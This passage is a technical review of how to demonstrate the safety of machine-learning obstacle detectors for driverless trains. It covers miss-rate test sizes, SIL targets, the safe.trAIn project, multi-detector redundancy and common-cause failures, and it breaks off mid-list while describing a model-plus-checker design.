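*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the Siemens task to demonstrate a method that combines the two routes. The method divides the square into 62,500 cells, estimates how often inputs fall into each cell and how often the network errs there, and adds up the products. It gives an error probability of 0.0049 per decision, five times the competition's target, with a 97.5% upper bound that is almost identical.

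Even that figure looks too low, because the same network misclassified 1.8% of its test points, more than three times the supposed upper bound. One possible reason is that most cells may contain no data, and the method gives an empty cell the label that the network predicts most often there. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors. The bound also seems to contain an error, since the paper's formula gives about 0.0088 with the variance printed in the results. Counting errors on fresh points would have been more informative here than this calculation.

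Schäbe has since put more emphasis on the design of the whole system. In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*, Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) take SIL 2 as the typical requirement for automatic train operation and calculate that a test would need 3 × 10⁶ to 3 × 10⁷ hours. They state a confidence level of 90%, although the factor of three corresponds to 95%. They consider such a test difficult even with many systems running in parallel, and turn to layers of protection that combine machine vision with conventional safety devices and a human operator.

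They also write that the 2020 paper assumed there must be an additional device that engineers can prove safe by conventional methods. The paper offered such a device, which checks every dangerous decision and can block it, only as an option for avoiding an extensive assessment of the AI. This option is hard to use for an obstacle detector, because a device simple enough for a conventional proof would have to detect whether someone is on the track.

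Shubinsky and colleagues suggest a check that would help with the statistical route. Signals, control cabinets and the masts that carry the overhead line stand at known positions, so a train can automatically check whether its cameras recognise each of them at the right distance. A train that passes 1,000 masts an hour collects 300,000 results in 300 hours without anybody labelling an image. These results are good evidence that the camera is working and the lens is clean, but they provide little evidence about whether the network recognises a child in a dark coat.

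Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, propose a way to make representativeness easier to check. Developers would divide the operational design domain into many small, precisely described parts, then confirm for each part that the training data cover it and that the network performs well there. They think such measures might allow a single machine learning component to reach a level similar to Basic Integrity, or perhaps an initial level of safety integrity. This roughly matches Braband and Schäbe's limit of SIL 1. Automated driving functions can require more than that. Later work by Braband and others, cited by Thomas and Conrad, sets targets for these functions that start at SIL 1 and reach SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

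## Testing an obstacle detector for a driverless regional train

Before engineers can test a detector statistically, they have to decide how many errors to allow and how to count them. The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, addressed both questions for a driverless regional train. The partners included Siemens, two Fraunhofer research institutes and three TÜV assessment companies. The train would run on open lines, so it would have to detect people on the track and objects heavy enough to injure its passengers, such as trees, rocks and cars. The partners built a prototype detector and drafted a safety case for it, but did not aim to prove safety completely.

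### From "as good as a driver" to 1%

German rules require train drivers to watch the line, the signals, the level crossings and the overhead wire, and to look out for anything that could endanger the train. The rules rely on common sense and set no limit on how often a driver may overlook a fallen tree, but a detector needs a numerical limit. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a conference talk about the project, gives the target as "overall as good as driver". European law allows a company to justify a risk by comparison with a similar system, which here is the human driver.

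Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *safe.trAIn*, Siemens Mobility's final report, put the driver's error probability at 1%, a figure from Hinzen's 1993 work on human error in railways. The project's safety experts also drew up event trees, diagrams of what can happen after an obstacle appears, and derived the same limit for the detector, which may fail on at most 1% of the occasions when it has to act, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻².

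A target set relative to the driver's performance has the practical advantage that it can be applied without knowing how often trains meet obstacles. If the driver and the detector both miss one obstacle in a hundred, replacing the driver with the detector leaves the number of missed obstacles unchanged. Converting an hourly target into a permitted miss rate requires an estimate of how often obstacles occur.

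The weak point is the 1% miss rate assumed for drivers, a single round figure for a task that varies with light, speed and fatigue. If drivers miss only 0.3% of obstacles, a detector that misses 1% would miss more than three times as many, and showing that a detector misses no more than 0.3% would take about 1,000 encounters instead of 300. An earlier German project, ATO-Sense, measured in simulators how reliably and quickly people notice obstacles, which is a better basis than a general error rate. Testing drivers and the detector side by side would take about 1,200 encounters each if both miss 1%. That test would have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the detector's miss rate is at most one percentage point higher than the drivers'.

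### Where 1% falls on the SIL scale

Meller and colleagues chose the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as their measure because regional trains very rarely meet a dangerous obstacle, apparently less than once a year. The low-demand table of IEC 61508 applies only when demands are that rare, and it sets the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 at a PFD of 1%. Meller and colleagues equate 1% with SIL 2 and add that ATO-Risk, the project on acceptable risk for driverless trains, supports this level. Strictly, a PFD of exactly 1% still belongs to SIL 1, and SIL 2 requires a lower value.

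The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 matters when someone looks up how much evidence is needed. Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 lists 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 3,000 for SIL 2. Since the project has a specific target, 300 is the relevant number, but an assessor who sees only the label "SIL 2" could reasonably ask for 3,000.

The detector's SIL also depends on how rare obstacles are. At one demand a year, a 1% miss rate means about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which the hourly table places in SIL 1, just short of SIL 2. At one demand every 1,000 hours, the rate used in earlier examples, the same detector fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour and does not reach even SIL 1. To stay within the 10⁻⁷ per hour that Gleirscher and colleagues set for their freight train, it could meet only one dangerous obstacle every 100,000 hours, or one every twenty years for a train that runs 5,000 hours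 a year.

The safety analysis of automatic train functions by Europe's Rail cannot be used to check the SIL, because it leaves perception to a separate study and derives no SIL for it. It notes that detection and reaction are hard to separate, because one module recognises the obstacle and another selects the response. If the detector misses the obstacle in 1% of encounters and the reaction fails in a further 0.5%, the train fails to respond in about 1.5% of encounters. This is worse than the driver figure if that figure includes the driver's reaction.

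### When PFD equals one minus recall

Developers of detectors rarely measure a PFD. They measure recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

recall = detected obstacles / (detected obstacles + missed obstacles).

The project set PFD equal to 1 − recall, so the target became a recall of 99%. This is correct only if "obstacle" means the same thing in both measures. A demand is an occasion when the train must react, whereas computer vision researchers usually calculate recall over all objects in all images.

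Suppose a test contains 100 people on the track, each visible in 200 successive images. The first detector misses each person in 20 of the 200 images but recognises everyone early enough for the train to stop. Its recall over images is 90%, and the train hits nobody. The second detector recognises 99 people in every image and the remaining person in none. Its recall over images is 99%, but the train hits that person. Only recall over encounters, which is 100% for the first detector and 99% for the second, corresponds to the PFD. Zeller's plan sensibly has testers calculate recall on a set of scenarios, using recorded data with known correct answers, and judge each result against the definition of the safety function.

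That definition has to specify where an obstacle counts. The project divided the space ahead of the train into three areas. In the observation area, the system only tracks objects. In the warning area, it prepares to react. In the danger area, around the train's path, any object triggers an immediate reaction. The operator also has to list which objects the train must brake for and which it may ignore. Moving an object from one list to the other changes the recall, even if the detector stays the same.

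A test of the detector also has to specify how early a detection must come. The safe.trAIn project required a range of 600 m, which its prototype did not reach, according to *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, TÜV NORD's summary of its work as an assessor. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 560 m to stop. If the detector recognises a person only at 300 m, the train is still going about 80 km/h when it reaches them, so the encounter counts as a miss. Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a driverless demonstrator whose remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes. That project checked its distance measurements up to 100 m. A train braking at the same rate can stop within that distance if it is going no faster than about 50 km/h.

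Recall does not measure false alarms, so a detector that reports an obstacle in every image has perfect recall, even though it would never let the train depart. In the Europe's Rail demonstrator, false alarms came mostly from people standing behind the safety line on platforms and from trains on the next track in curves. Developers can reduce such alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but they must do this before the recall test, because a less sensitive detector will probably also miss more people.

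### The number of encounters

Showing a limit of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 independent encounters without a miss. If the plan allows one miss, the number of encounters n has to satisfy

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes 473. The table also shows how often a detector that is better than the driver would pass the test at 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Encounters, 95% | Encounters, 99% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
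|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 662 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 838 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 2,010 | 77% | over 99% |

A detector exactly as good as the driver has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the shortest test, which uses 299 encounters and permits no misses. One that misses half as many obstacles still fails this test more often than not. Although the target may be only to match the driver, a supplier who wants to pass with 299 encounters needs a detector close to ten times better. If the detector is only twice as good, a longer test that permits some misses is the better plan, as long as the supplier fixes the permitted number in advance.

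These numbers are small by the standards of machine learning, where data sets contain many thousands of images. Staging a detector's 299 encounters might take only a few weeks, but it is difficult to ensure that they can be treated as 299 independent demands from the train's future service.

### What makes a test set valid evidence

The formula assumes that each test encounter is a random draw from the operational profile, but ordinary service supplies too few encounters with dangerous obstacles. A hundred trains that each meet less than one such obstacle a year would need more than three years to meet 299, and a single trial train will probably meet none. The follow-up project AutomatedTrain fitted the technology to a real train. Global Railway Review quotes Siemens Mobility's Marc Ludwig as saying that it demonstrates that fully automated driving on open lines is feasible, but showing feasibility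 provides little evidence that the miss rate is as low as 1%.

The safe.trAIn partners therefore staged encounters on the grounds of a freight railway in Berlin-Spandau, where a vehicle carrying the sensors approached dummies of people and cars. The engineers planned the scenarios with a three-step method from the car industry. They described a situation in words, turned the description into ranges for quantities such as distance or light, and picked a value within each range. If the engineers pick each value as often as they expect it in service, the measured recall estimates the recall in service. If they space the values evenly or favour hard cases, they have to weight the results before comparing them with 1%.

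Nobody has good figures for how common each kind of dangerous obstacle is on regional lines. Collision reports are one source, but they may overrepresent obstacles that drivers failed to see.

*Independence.* Each encounter should count as one demand, however many images it contains. Statisticians describe the loss of information from similar observations with a correlation ρ between the results within a group. If N images come in groups of m, they are worth about

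N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent images. Thirty approaches with 200 images each make 6,000 images. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 60, and at ρ = 1 they are worth 30. A test without any misses gives no data from which to estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to assume 1 and count approaches.

The same formula applies when approaches are grouped by dummy. If testers make 300 approaches to ten dummies, and the detector responds to each dummy in much the same way every time, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 300.

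A model may do better on images it has learned from, so the test set must contain none of them. Randomly splitting the images from one recording between the training and test sets is a common mistake, because images in the test set then have near-copies in the training set. Dividing the data by recording day or location avoids this. The project listed "inappropriate data splitting" as one of 22 AI safety concerns.

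Test data can also leak into the model less obviously, through the developers. In safe.trAIn, they used test results to improve the models step by step. This is a sensible way to develop a detector, but a test that has guided development can no longer serve as the final one. Suppose developers try 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 1%, on the same 299 encounters. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Real versions make similar errors, so the actual chance is lower, though still above 5%. The final test therefore needs a separate set of encounters that nobody looks at until the model is frozen.

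After a model is retrained, a tester can replay 299 recorded encounters in an afternoon, whereas a railway that relies on failure-free operating hours has to start again from zero. The project's automated process repeats all the tests on every changed model and updates the safety case. But each time a replay leads to another change, the set of recordings becomes less useful as a test, so a supplier who retrains every few months also needs new encounters.

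The measured recall can only be as accurate as the labels that record what was really there. If the labellers and the detector both overlook a person crouching in the dark, the test does not register a miss, and both are likely to fail on the same difficult images. If labellers leave out 2% of the people on the track and the detector misses exactly those people, the measured recall is 100%, but the true PFD is 2%, twice the limit of 1%. Label errors of this kind therefore have to be well below 1%. Staged tests have an advantage because the tester put the dummy on the track and knows where it is. For other data, the project's labelling process combined manual inspection with automatic checks.

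Some encounters in service will fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the detector was designed. Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector fails on all of them. At a limit of 1%, less than 1% of encounters may therefore come from outside the ODD, even if the detector is perfect inside it.

A monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs can relax the rule. The project tried PROWL, a method that stores typical features of every kind of object in the ODD and flags anything that resembles none of them. In Zeller's examples it correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. Suppose 2% of encounters are out of scope and the monitor catches at least 80% of them. The remaining 0.4% leaves the detector an allowance of 0.6% for misses inside the scope, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 500 encounters without a miss. Showing that the monitor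 catches 80% takes only 14 successes, but those 14 must represent situations that nobody foresaw, and it is hard to see how anyone could sample them. The monitor must also tell strange objects from strange backgrounds, which Zeller names as a difficulty.

### Whether a set of images can ever be large enough

A common objection is that no test set can cover all the images a camera might take. The number of possible black-and-white pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey has 2.4 million digits. Three hundred encounters, or even three hundred million, would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

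The number is right, but the conclusion does not follow for a target of 1%. The required sample size depends on the share of encounters that the detector misses and hardly at all on how many different encounters are possible. If the detector misses 1% of encounters, each randomly drawn encounter has a 1% chance of revealing a miss, whether there are ten thousand possible encounters or too many to list. For the same reason, an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a small country as in a large one.

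The objection is stronger for stricter targets, since a limit of one miss in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters. It is also stronger when an average hides a group that the detector always misses. Suppose wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the people on the track and the detector never recognises them. The chance that 299 random encounters include none of them is 22%. The detector can therefore pass the test and meet the 1% limit while missing every wheelchair user. A human driver's lapses are probably spread more evenly over the people they endanger. Zeller's word "overall" allows for this imbalance, but passengers and courts may well not accept it.

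The objection is also persuasive when the sample isn't random, because a set of recordings chosen for convenience can grow to millions of images and still contain no snow.

### Estimates for particular situations

Estimating the miss rate separately for each situation is one way to avoid the problem with averages. The project had two safety goals, protecting people on the track and protecting passengers from heavy obstacles. If the detector misses nothing in 299 test encounters, 269 with people and 30 with heavy obstacles, the result supports a miss rate of at most 1% overall but at most 9.5% for heavy obstacles. Showing 1% for both takes 299 encounters of each type with no misses.

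The number of encounters needed rises with the number of situations. Eight situations, such as the combinations of day or night, dry or wet, and straight or curved track, need about 2,400 encounters. If the supplier wants 95% confidence that all eight claims are true, each claim needs a higher confidence level, which takes 505 encounters per situation, or about 4,000 in total.

The railway can let the train behave differently in different conditions. The project's operational design domain (ODD) distinguishes conditions in which the train may run normally from those in which it must slow down, have a human supervise it or stop automatic operation. If the detector has passed 600 encounters in daylight but only 60 in heavy rain, the evidence supports a miss rate of at most 0.5% in daylight and 5% in heavy rain. The train could then run at full speed in daylight and slowly in heavy rain until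 more results come in. This requires a dependable way to tell during the journey which conditions apply.

The Fraunhofer institutes automated the search for situations in which the pedestrian detector performed poorly. According to *safe.trAIn* by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, the institutes extracted images of pedestrians from RailSem19, a public set of railway images, and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to assign attributes such as age, clothing and posture. An algorithm then searched for combinations of up to four attributes for which the detector did much worse than average. It found five especially weak groups, and the engineers could relate each to the ODD.

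The machine-made attributes were the least reliable part of the test. CLIP was accurate for a range of attributes on synthetic images. On real images, it recognised age and gender fairly well but had trouble with clothing details, accessories and posture. Such labelling errors can hide a weakness in the detector. If the detector misses 5% of crouching people and 0.5% of others, and half of the people labelled "crouching" are actually standing, the measured miss rate for crouching people is 2.75% instead of 5%.

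Searching through many groups also turns up apparent weaknesses that are not real. If a detector's true miss rate is 2% in each of 100 separate groups of 50 people, about two groups will show four or more misses by chance alone, an observed miss rate of at least 8%. Developers should test an apparently weak group with new encounters before concluding that the weakness is real.

Checking combinations is more feasible than it sounds, because each encounter tests many of them at once. If every attribute has three possible values, four attributes have 81 combinations, and 24,300 evenly spread encounters put 300 in each. The same encounters also provide 300 for each combination in every other set of four attributes. A simulator can run that many encounters, though they are too many to stage with dummies.

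### What simulated encounters can contribute

Test drives on a working railway are hard to arrange, so the partners built a virtual test field, a software environment that ran the detector on recorded data from Berlin-Spandau and on synthetic images and automatically calculated recall and other measures. Simulated encounters come with perfect labels, and a tester can produce thousands of them in conditions that would be dangerous or rare on a real line.

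Tests on simulated images are evidence about the real train only if the detector responds to simulated and real images in the same way. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the project could not demonstrate this. Methods exist for measuring the gap between synthetic and real data, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that convincingly shows the gap is harmless.

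A simple bound shows how much this costs. A detector can miss a real obstacle either because it would also miss the simulated version or because it detects the simulated version and misses the real one. So

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share of encounters detected only in simulation.

Suppose a supplier allots half of the 1% to the simulated miss rate and half to the gap between simulation and reality. Millions of simulated runs can easily show that the simulated miss rate is below 0.5%. To show that the gap is also below 0.5%, the supplier has to stage about 600 encounters both in reality and in the simulator and find no case that the detector gets right only in simulation. But 299 real encounters without a miss would have shown directly that the miss rate is below 1%. Unless the supplier has another argument that the gap is small, simulation doesn't reduce the number of real encounters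 needed to test the average miss rate.

Simulation remains useful for finding faults even if the simulator is imperfect, because testers can check its results on the test track. If the detector misses a simulated child behind a signal post, they can recreate the scene there and see whether the weakness is real.

### Five kinds of evidence

The partners did not want to rely on testing alone. Their safety case rests on five pillars:

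- *Processes.* Developers show for each of the 22 concerns, from inaccurate labels to poor model design, that they have dealt with it.
- *Redundancy.* Detectors of different kinds, some without AI, watch the same track.
- *Understanding of causes.* Experts check that the system gives the right answers for the right reasons.
- *Testing.* Testers use real and simulated data and show that the tests cover enough.
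- *Monitoring in operation.* The system checks itself and its inputs while the train runs.

Only testing measures the 1% directly, but the other evidence can reveal faults that a test misses. For example, one method estimates how much a concept, such as a person on the rails, affects a model's decision. Zeller reports that "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" received identical scores for the class "obstacle", which suggested that the model was responding to something common to both scenes. If the common element was the rails, the model may be relying more on the background than on the person. A recall test would not show this as long as the background stayed the same.

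Zeller says that the pillars must balance and make up for each other's weaknesses, but gives no rule for how much of one replaces how much of another. Bayesian statistics can make the idea precise. For example, an assessor might assume that a detector is either good and misses 0.2% of obstacles, or bad and misses 3%. Starting from even odds, the assessor needs 104 encounters without a miss to be 95% sure that the detector is good. If the other pillars have already made the assessor 90% sure, 27 such encounters are enough.

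The large saving depends entirely on the 90%, and nobody has established how far a good labelling process or a plausible explanation should raise that figure. The project developed 20 metrics to support the argument, including one for the time an expert spends examining the model's results with an analysis tool. Weiß and colleagues found no accepted procedure for deciding when a property has enough metrics, and Zeller and Schnitzer leave many of the thresholds to expert judgement. A supplier would therefore be wise to plan for the full 299 encounters and use the other evidence to support the claim that those encounters were representative.

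### The concerns that remained open

Besides the gap between simulated and real data, Zeller and Schnitzer list three concerns that the project could not show to be under control.

Unreliability in rare cases is the hardest to define. Developers would have to identify the rare cases within the ODD and then show that the model handles them, and the train would need to reliably recognise inputs unlike the model's training data. The 1% target makes this less urgent, because cases that make up 0.1% of encounters can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate. But the project's own rule requires sufficient performance in these cases, and an average miss rate cannot show that. If "sufficient" means a miss rate of 1%, each type of rare case needs its own 299 encounters.

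The project did not address uncertainty, the requirement that the system should detect during the journey when its output is doubtful. This matters most for the situation-dependent approach, because a train can slow down in difficult conditions only if the system detects them.

The last concern is data drift, a gradual change in what the cameras see. Methods for detecting it exist, but the partners had not applied them to the train. Obstacles are rare, which keeps the test short but makes drift hard to notice. Suppose a fleet of 100 trains meets 100 dangerous obstacles a year and the detector's miss rate rises from 1% to 3%. The railway would then expect three misses a year instead of one, but a detector that still misses only 1% would have three or more misses in about one year in twelve. Monitoring therefore has to use signals that occur more often, such as changes in image quality or disagreements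 between sensors. Zeller and Schnitzer set aside concept drift, a change in what counts as an obstacle, arguing that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. People's clothes and scooters will change, though a monitor for data drift might catch that.

The TÜV companies reviewed the safety case as a concept. According to Meller and colleagues, they found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. TÜV NORD is more critical in its own summary. It considers the approach suitable in principle, but says the partners would have to carry it out more completely and thoroughly in many places, above all in proving that the safety measures work as claimed. The evidence was not yet as mature as it is for conventional software. TÜV NORD also expects the assessment of such systems to depend less on checking conformity with rules and more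 on individual expert judgement. This makes a measured miss rate more valuable, because experts can agree on how many obstacles the model missed even if they disagree about a saliency map, which shows the image regions that influenced the model.

The project also did not examine the software tools. These matter more than in conventional development, because a training program produces the model from examples and an error in that program is hard to find in the model. Testing the finished detector covers such errors to some extent, so the tools that most need scrutiny are those that select the test encounters, compare the outputs with the labels and count the misses. If one of these tools drops unreadable recordings without warning, and those are the ones made in the dark, the detector may pass without being tested on any night recordings.

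## Combining several detectors on a driverless freight train

About 300 encounters can show that a detector misses no more than 1% of obstacles, but the freight train that Gleirscher and colleagues analysed needs much more reliable detection. They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil its images, twice a day. To stay within their limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it may miss only about one in 830,000 of these. They conclude from results published by 2023 that neural networks and conventional image processing both miss at least 2%, so no single detector comes close. They therefore propose a train with six detectors and calculate that the combination would stay far below the limit.

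In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) corrected and extended the analysis. Their report comes from an Airbus-led project on aircraft, but the group at the University of Bremen did not have enough aircraft data, so it used the freight train as its example.

### How the six detectors vote

The detectors work in pairs. In each pair, one channel uses a trained network and the other uses conventional image processing, in which programmers write the rules for finding edges and shapes. A second network with different training would also be acceptable in place of the conventional processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and passes on the shorter distance if their estimates differ. If the channels' results conflict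 for long, the voter reports a fault.

Three such pairs, with different training and different software, feed a final voter. The train may continue only while all three report a clear line, known as a three-out-of-three arrangement. Unless a voter fails, an obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it.

Stopping the train whenever any channel reports an obstacle causes many false alarms. Suppose each of the six channels reports an obstacle in 4% of images of an empty track. If these errors are independent, at least one channel raises a false alarm in 22% of images, and at ten images a second the train would hardly move. The software would have to ignore very brief alarms, which would also delay its reaction to real obstacles.

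### Estimating how often one network misses

The calculation needs a miss probability for each channel, and Peleska and colleagues describe two tests that estimate it for a trained network. In the simpler test, testers show the network n independently chosen images of obstacles and count the misses. If p̂ is the share it misses, the upper confidence limit is

p̂ + 1/(2n) + z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. If the network misses about 4%, it takes about 368,000 images to bring this limit within 0.1 percentage points of the measured rate.

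Peleska and colleagues distrust this test because nobody can show that the images are independent inputs for the network. Images that look quite different to a person may produce almost the same activity inside it. They therefore prefer a test that sorts images by how the network responds. Two images belong to the same class if a tester can turn one into the other through intermediate images without the network's answer ever changing. Obstacles that the network recognises fall into different classes from those it misses.

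Testers then draw random images in batches, each large enough to include every known class at least once. Finding the required batch size is an example of the coupon collector's problem, in which most of the draws are spent finding the last few classes. The worked example has ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, so there are 330 classes, each with a probability of about 0.00012. Finding them all takes 52,617 images on average. Batches of 90,000 were always large enough in simulations, and five batches make 450,000 images.

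In the example, this test gives an upper limit of about 2.1% of all images at 99.9% confidence. The hazard calculation uses the share of obstacles that the network misses. Only half of the images show an obstacle, so the limit for that share is about 4.2%.

There may also be a class that nobody has found. Peleska and colleagues cautiously assume that the network misses every obstacle in such a class, and estimate that its probability is at most 10⁻⁵, because a more common class would have appeared in the test. The formula for failure-free demands gives a similar upper limit of 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, at 95% confidence, for a class with no example in 450,000 images.

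These numbers illustrate the method and do not describe a real detector. No public collection of images of real railway obstacles existed at the time, so the group made up the classes and their probabilities. It had tried the sorting method only on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Even with real data, it expects testers to rely heavily on altered or artificial images, so the gap between simulation and reality would again be a problem.

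### From miss rates to a hazard rate

To combine the channels, Gleirscher and colleagues model one pair as a continuous-time Markov chain. This is a set of states with a rate for each jump between them, where the next jump depends only on the current state. Each state records what is in front of the train, what each camera delivers, each channel's result and what the voter reports. A model checker, a program that works through all the states, calculates the probability that there is an obstacle but the voter reports neither an obstacle nor a fault. The result keeps the two channels' miss probabilities as symbols, so engineers can insert better values later.

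With 4% for each channel, a pair misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of obstacles. Sensor and voter faults hardly affect this result. With one encounter every 12 hours, the hazard rates are

one pair: 0.0016 / 12 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

three pairs: 0.0016³ / 12 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The first paper gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one pair, an error that the later report corrects. A single pair fails 13 times as often as SIL 1 allows, while three pairs fail less often than the strictest SIL 4 limit. The same formula gives the rates for better and worse channels.

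| Each channel misses | One pair, per hour | Two pairs, per hour | Three pairs, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 4% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Even channels that miss one obstacle in ten would meet the limit of 10⁻⁷. Testing a channel on 250 independent encounters could show that it is this good, because ten or fewer misses would put its miss rate below 10% at 99.9% confidence. Several hundred thousand images therefore give more precision than the calculation requires.

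The assumed 4% is only a rough guide. Railway experts found the inputs plausible, but the supporting results come from general work on image classification, where the objects are usually large and close, but a person 500 m down the line fills only a few pixels. On the other hand, the figure applies to a single image, and a train takes many as it approaches an obstacle.

Better channels would also allow a less strict voting rule. Peleska and colleagues suggest two-out-of-three, in which the train continues if two pairs report a clear line, so one pair's false alarm no longer stops it. By the same calculation, this rule meets the limit if each channel's miss rate is no more than about 2.5%.

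The formula for three pairs omits the final voter, so its result of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour is not the rate for the whole detector. A SIL 4 voter may fail up to 10⁻⁸ times an hour, about 30 times that figure. The total would still be well below 10⁻⁷. The later report leaves a more reliable voter to future work.

### What a shared cause does to the result

The model treats each channel's miss as a separate random event. This assumes that the channels fail independently, which the model checker does not establish.

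A smaller example shows how much depends on this. Two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that defeats both at once. They then miss together in

0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

of encounters, eleven times as often. Adding a third detector with the same weakness barely helps, because the shared 0.1% remains. If a share β of the misses is common to all the detectors, no number of them can improve the miss rate by more than a factor of 1/β. With a tenth in common, the most that redundancy can gain is a factor of ten, the width of one SIL band.

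The effect is much larger for the freight train because the calculation multiplies six probabilities. The next table still uses a 4% miss rate and one encounter every 12 hours.

| Share of each channel's misses common to all six | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 33,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

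If one miss in a hundred has a common cause, the train with six detectors does not even reach SIL 1. An undiscovered class of obstacles is a similar problem. A class with a probability of 10⁻⁵ makes almost no difference to a channel that already misses 4%, but if all six channels miss it, it alone adds 8 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, eight times the limit.

Gleirscher and colleagues expect a camera to recognise dense fog by a series of identical images without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm by white noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, and the train makes an emergency stop. Thin fog is harder to recognise because it can leave the nearest masts sharp while hiding a person several hundred metres away. Darkness, low sun and dirt picked up on the journey can also affect all the cameras at once. An obstacle behind a bend is hidden from every sensor on the train.

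### Testing for independence

The Bremen group proposes to test whether the channels are independent by comparing the reasons for their answers. An algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's result in each image. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two quantities are related, then compares the two channels' pixels over many images. If it finds a relation, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. Ideally, one channel recognises a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

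A single condition can make two channels miss an obstacle even if they detect obstacles for independent reasons. For example, one channel may recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its grille, but snow can cover both. Gleirscher and colleagues' conclusion that such channels also miss obstacles independently therefore does not follow. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini expected separately written programs to fail together.

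The comparison, if applied literally, would also reject almost any pair of good detectors. Two channels that work properly should both respond to the part of the image where the obstacle is, so their pixels will be related from one image to the next. Finding no relation would be weak evidence of independence, because a shared cause behind one miss in 1,000 would be very hard to detect this way and would already put the train over the limit.

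Counting joint misses would answer the question directly, but they are too rare to measure without a long test. For the two detectors that each miss 1%, verifying each one separately takes about 300 encounters without a miss. Ruling out a joint miss rate of 0.11% takes about 2,800 encounters without a joint miss, and confirming 0.01% takes 30,000. For the six channels, the tester needs 2.5 million encounters in a row in which at least one channel finds the obstacle. At one encounter every 12 hours, that is 30 million hours. Six detectors are very probably safer than one, but a test that doesn't assume independence takes as long as testing a single detector for SIL 3.

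A smaller test can expose a strong dependence. In 2,500 encounters, a network with a 4% miss rate misses about 100 obstacles. If the conventional channel is independent, it should miss about four of those 100. If a tenth of the misses are common to both, it will miss about 13. A railway could run this check for each pair of channels and claim only as much benefit from redundancy as the results support. A factor of ten is realistic, but the calculation for the freight train assumes a factor of almost ten million.

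Sensors that work on different physical principles support the argument better than several programs that analyse camera images. Fog, at least, affects radar much less than it affects a camera, although Peleska and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the two sensors as independent from the outset.

### When the authors consider the rate acceptable

Gleirscher and colleagues call the calculated rate acceptable for freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They set that limit because nobody had published reliable miss rates for higher speeds. Their result requires SIL 4 development of the conventional parts and independence both within and between the three pairs. According to the later report, trains carrying dangerous goods may still need a driver on board, and driverless high-speed passenger trains are infeasible for now.

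The railway standard EN 50129 is a further obstacle, because it lets designers claim a benefit from redundancy only for random hardware faults. An assessor who follows it cannot accept multiplying the detectors' miss rates when the misses result from training. The Bremen group therefore turns to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows for faults that remain after training but sets no numerical target. There is a good reason for the restriction in EN 50129, even for a system with six different detectors. A shared cause can make several detectors miss at once, so the combined miss rate can be higher than the product of the separate rates.

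### Making the model prove that the track is clear

Another way to use an unreliable model is to have a simpler program check its answer. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents a proof of concept by the International Union of Railways (UIC) and the French software company CLEARSY. It adapts an idea that Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT published for cars in 2021. In the Bremen design, the train continues unless a detector finds an obstacle. Here it may continue only if the model finds a clear track and a conventional checker confirms it. The system works in four steps:

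1. A neural network receives an image from one camera and proposes a path of clear track.
2. The checker searches for a rail along each side of the path, in an image from a second camera.
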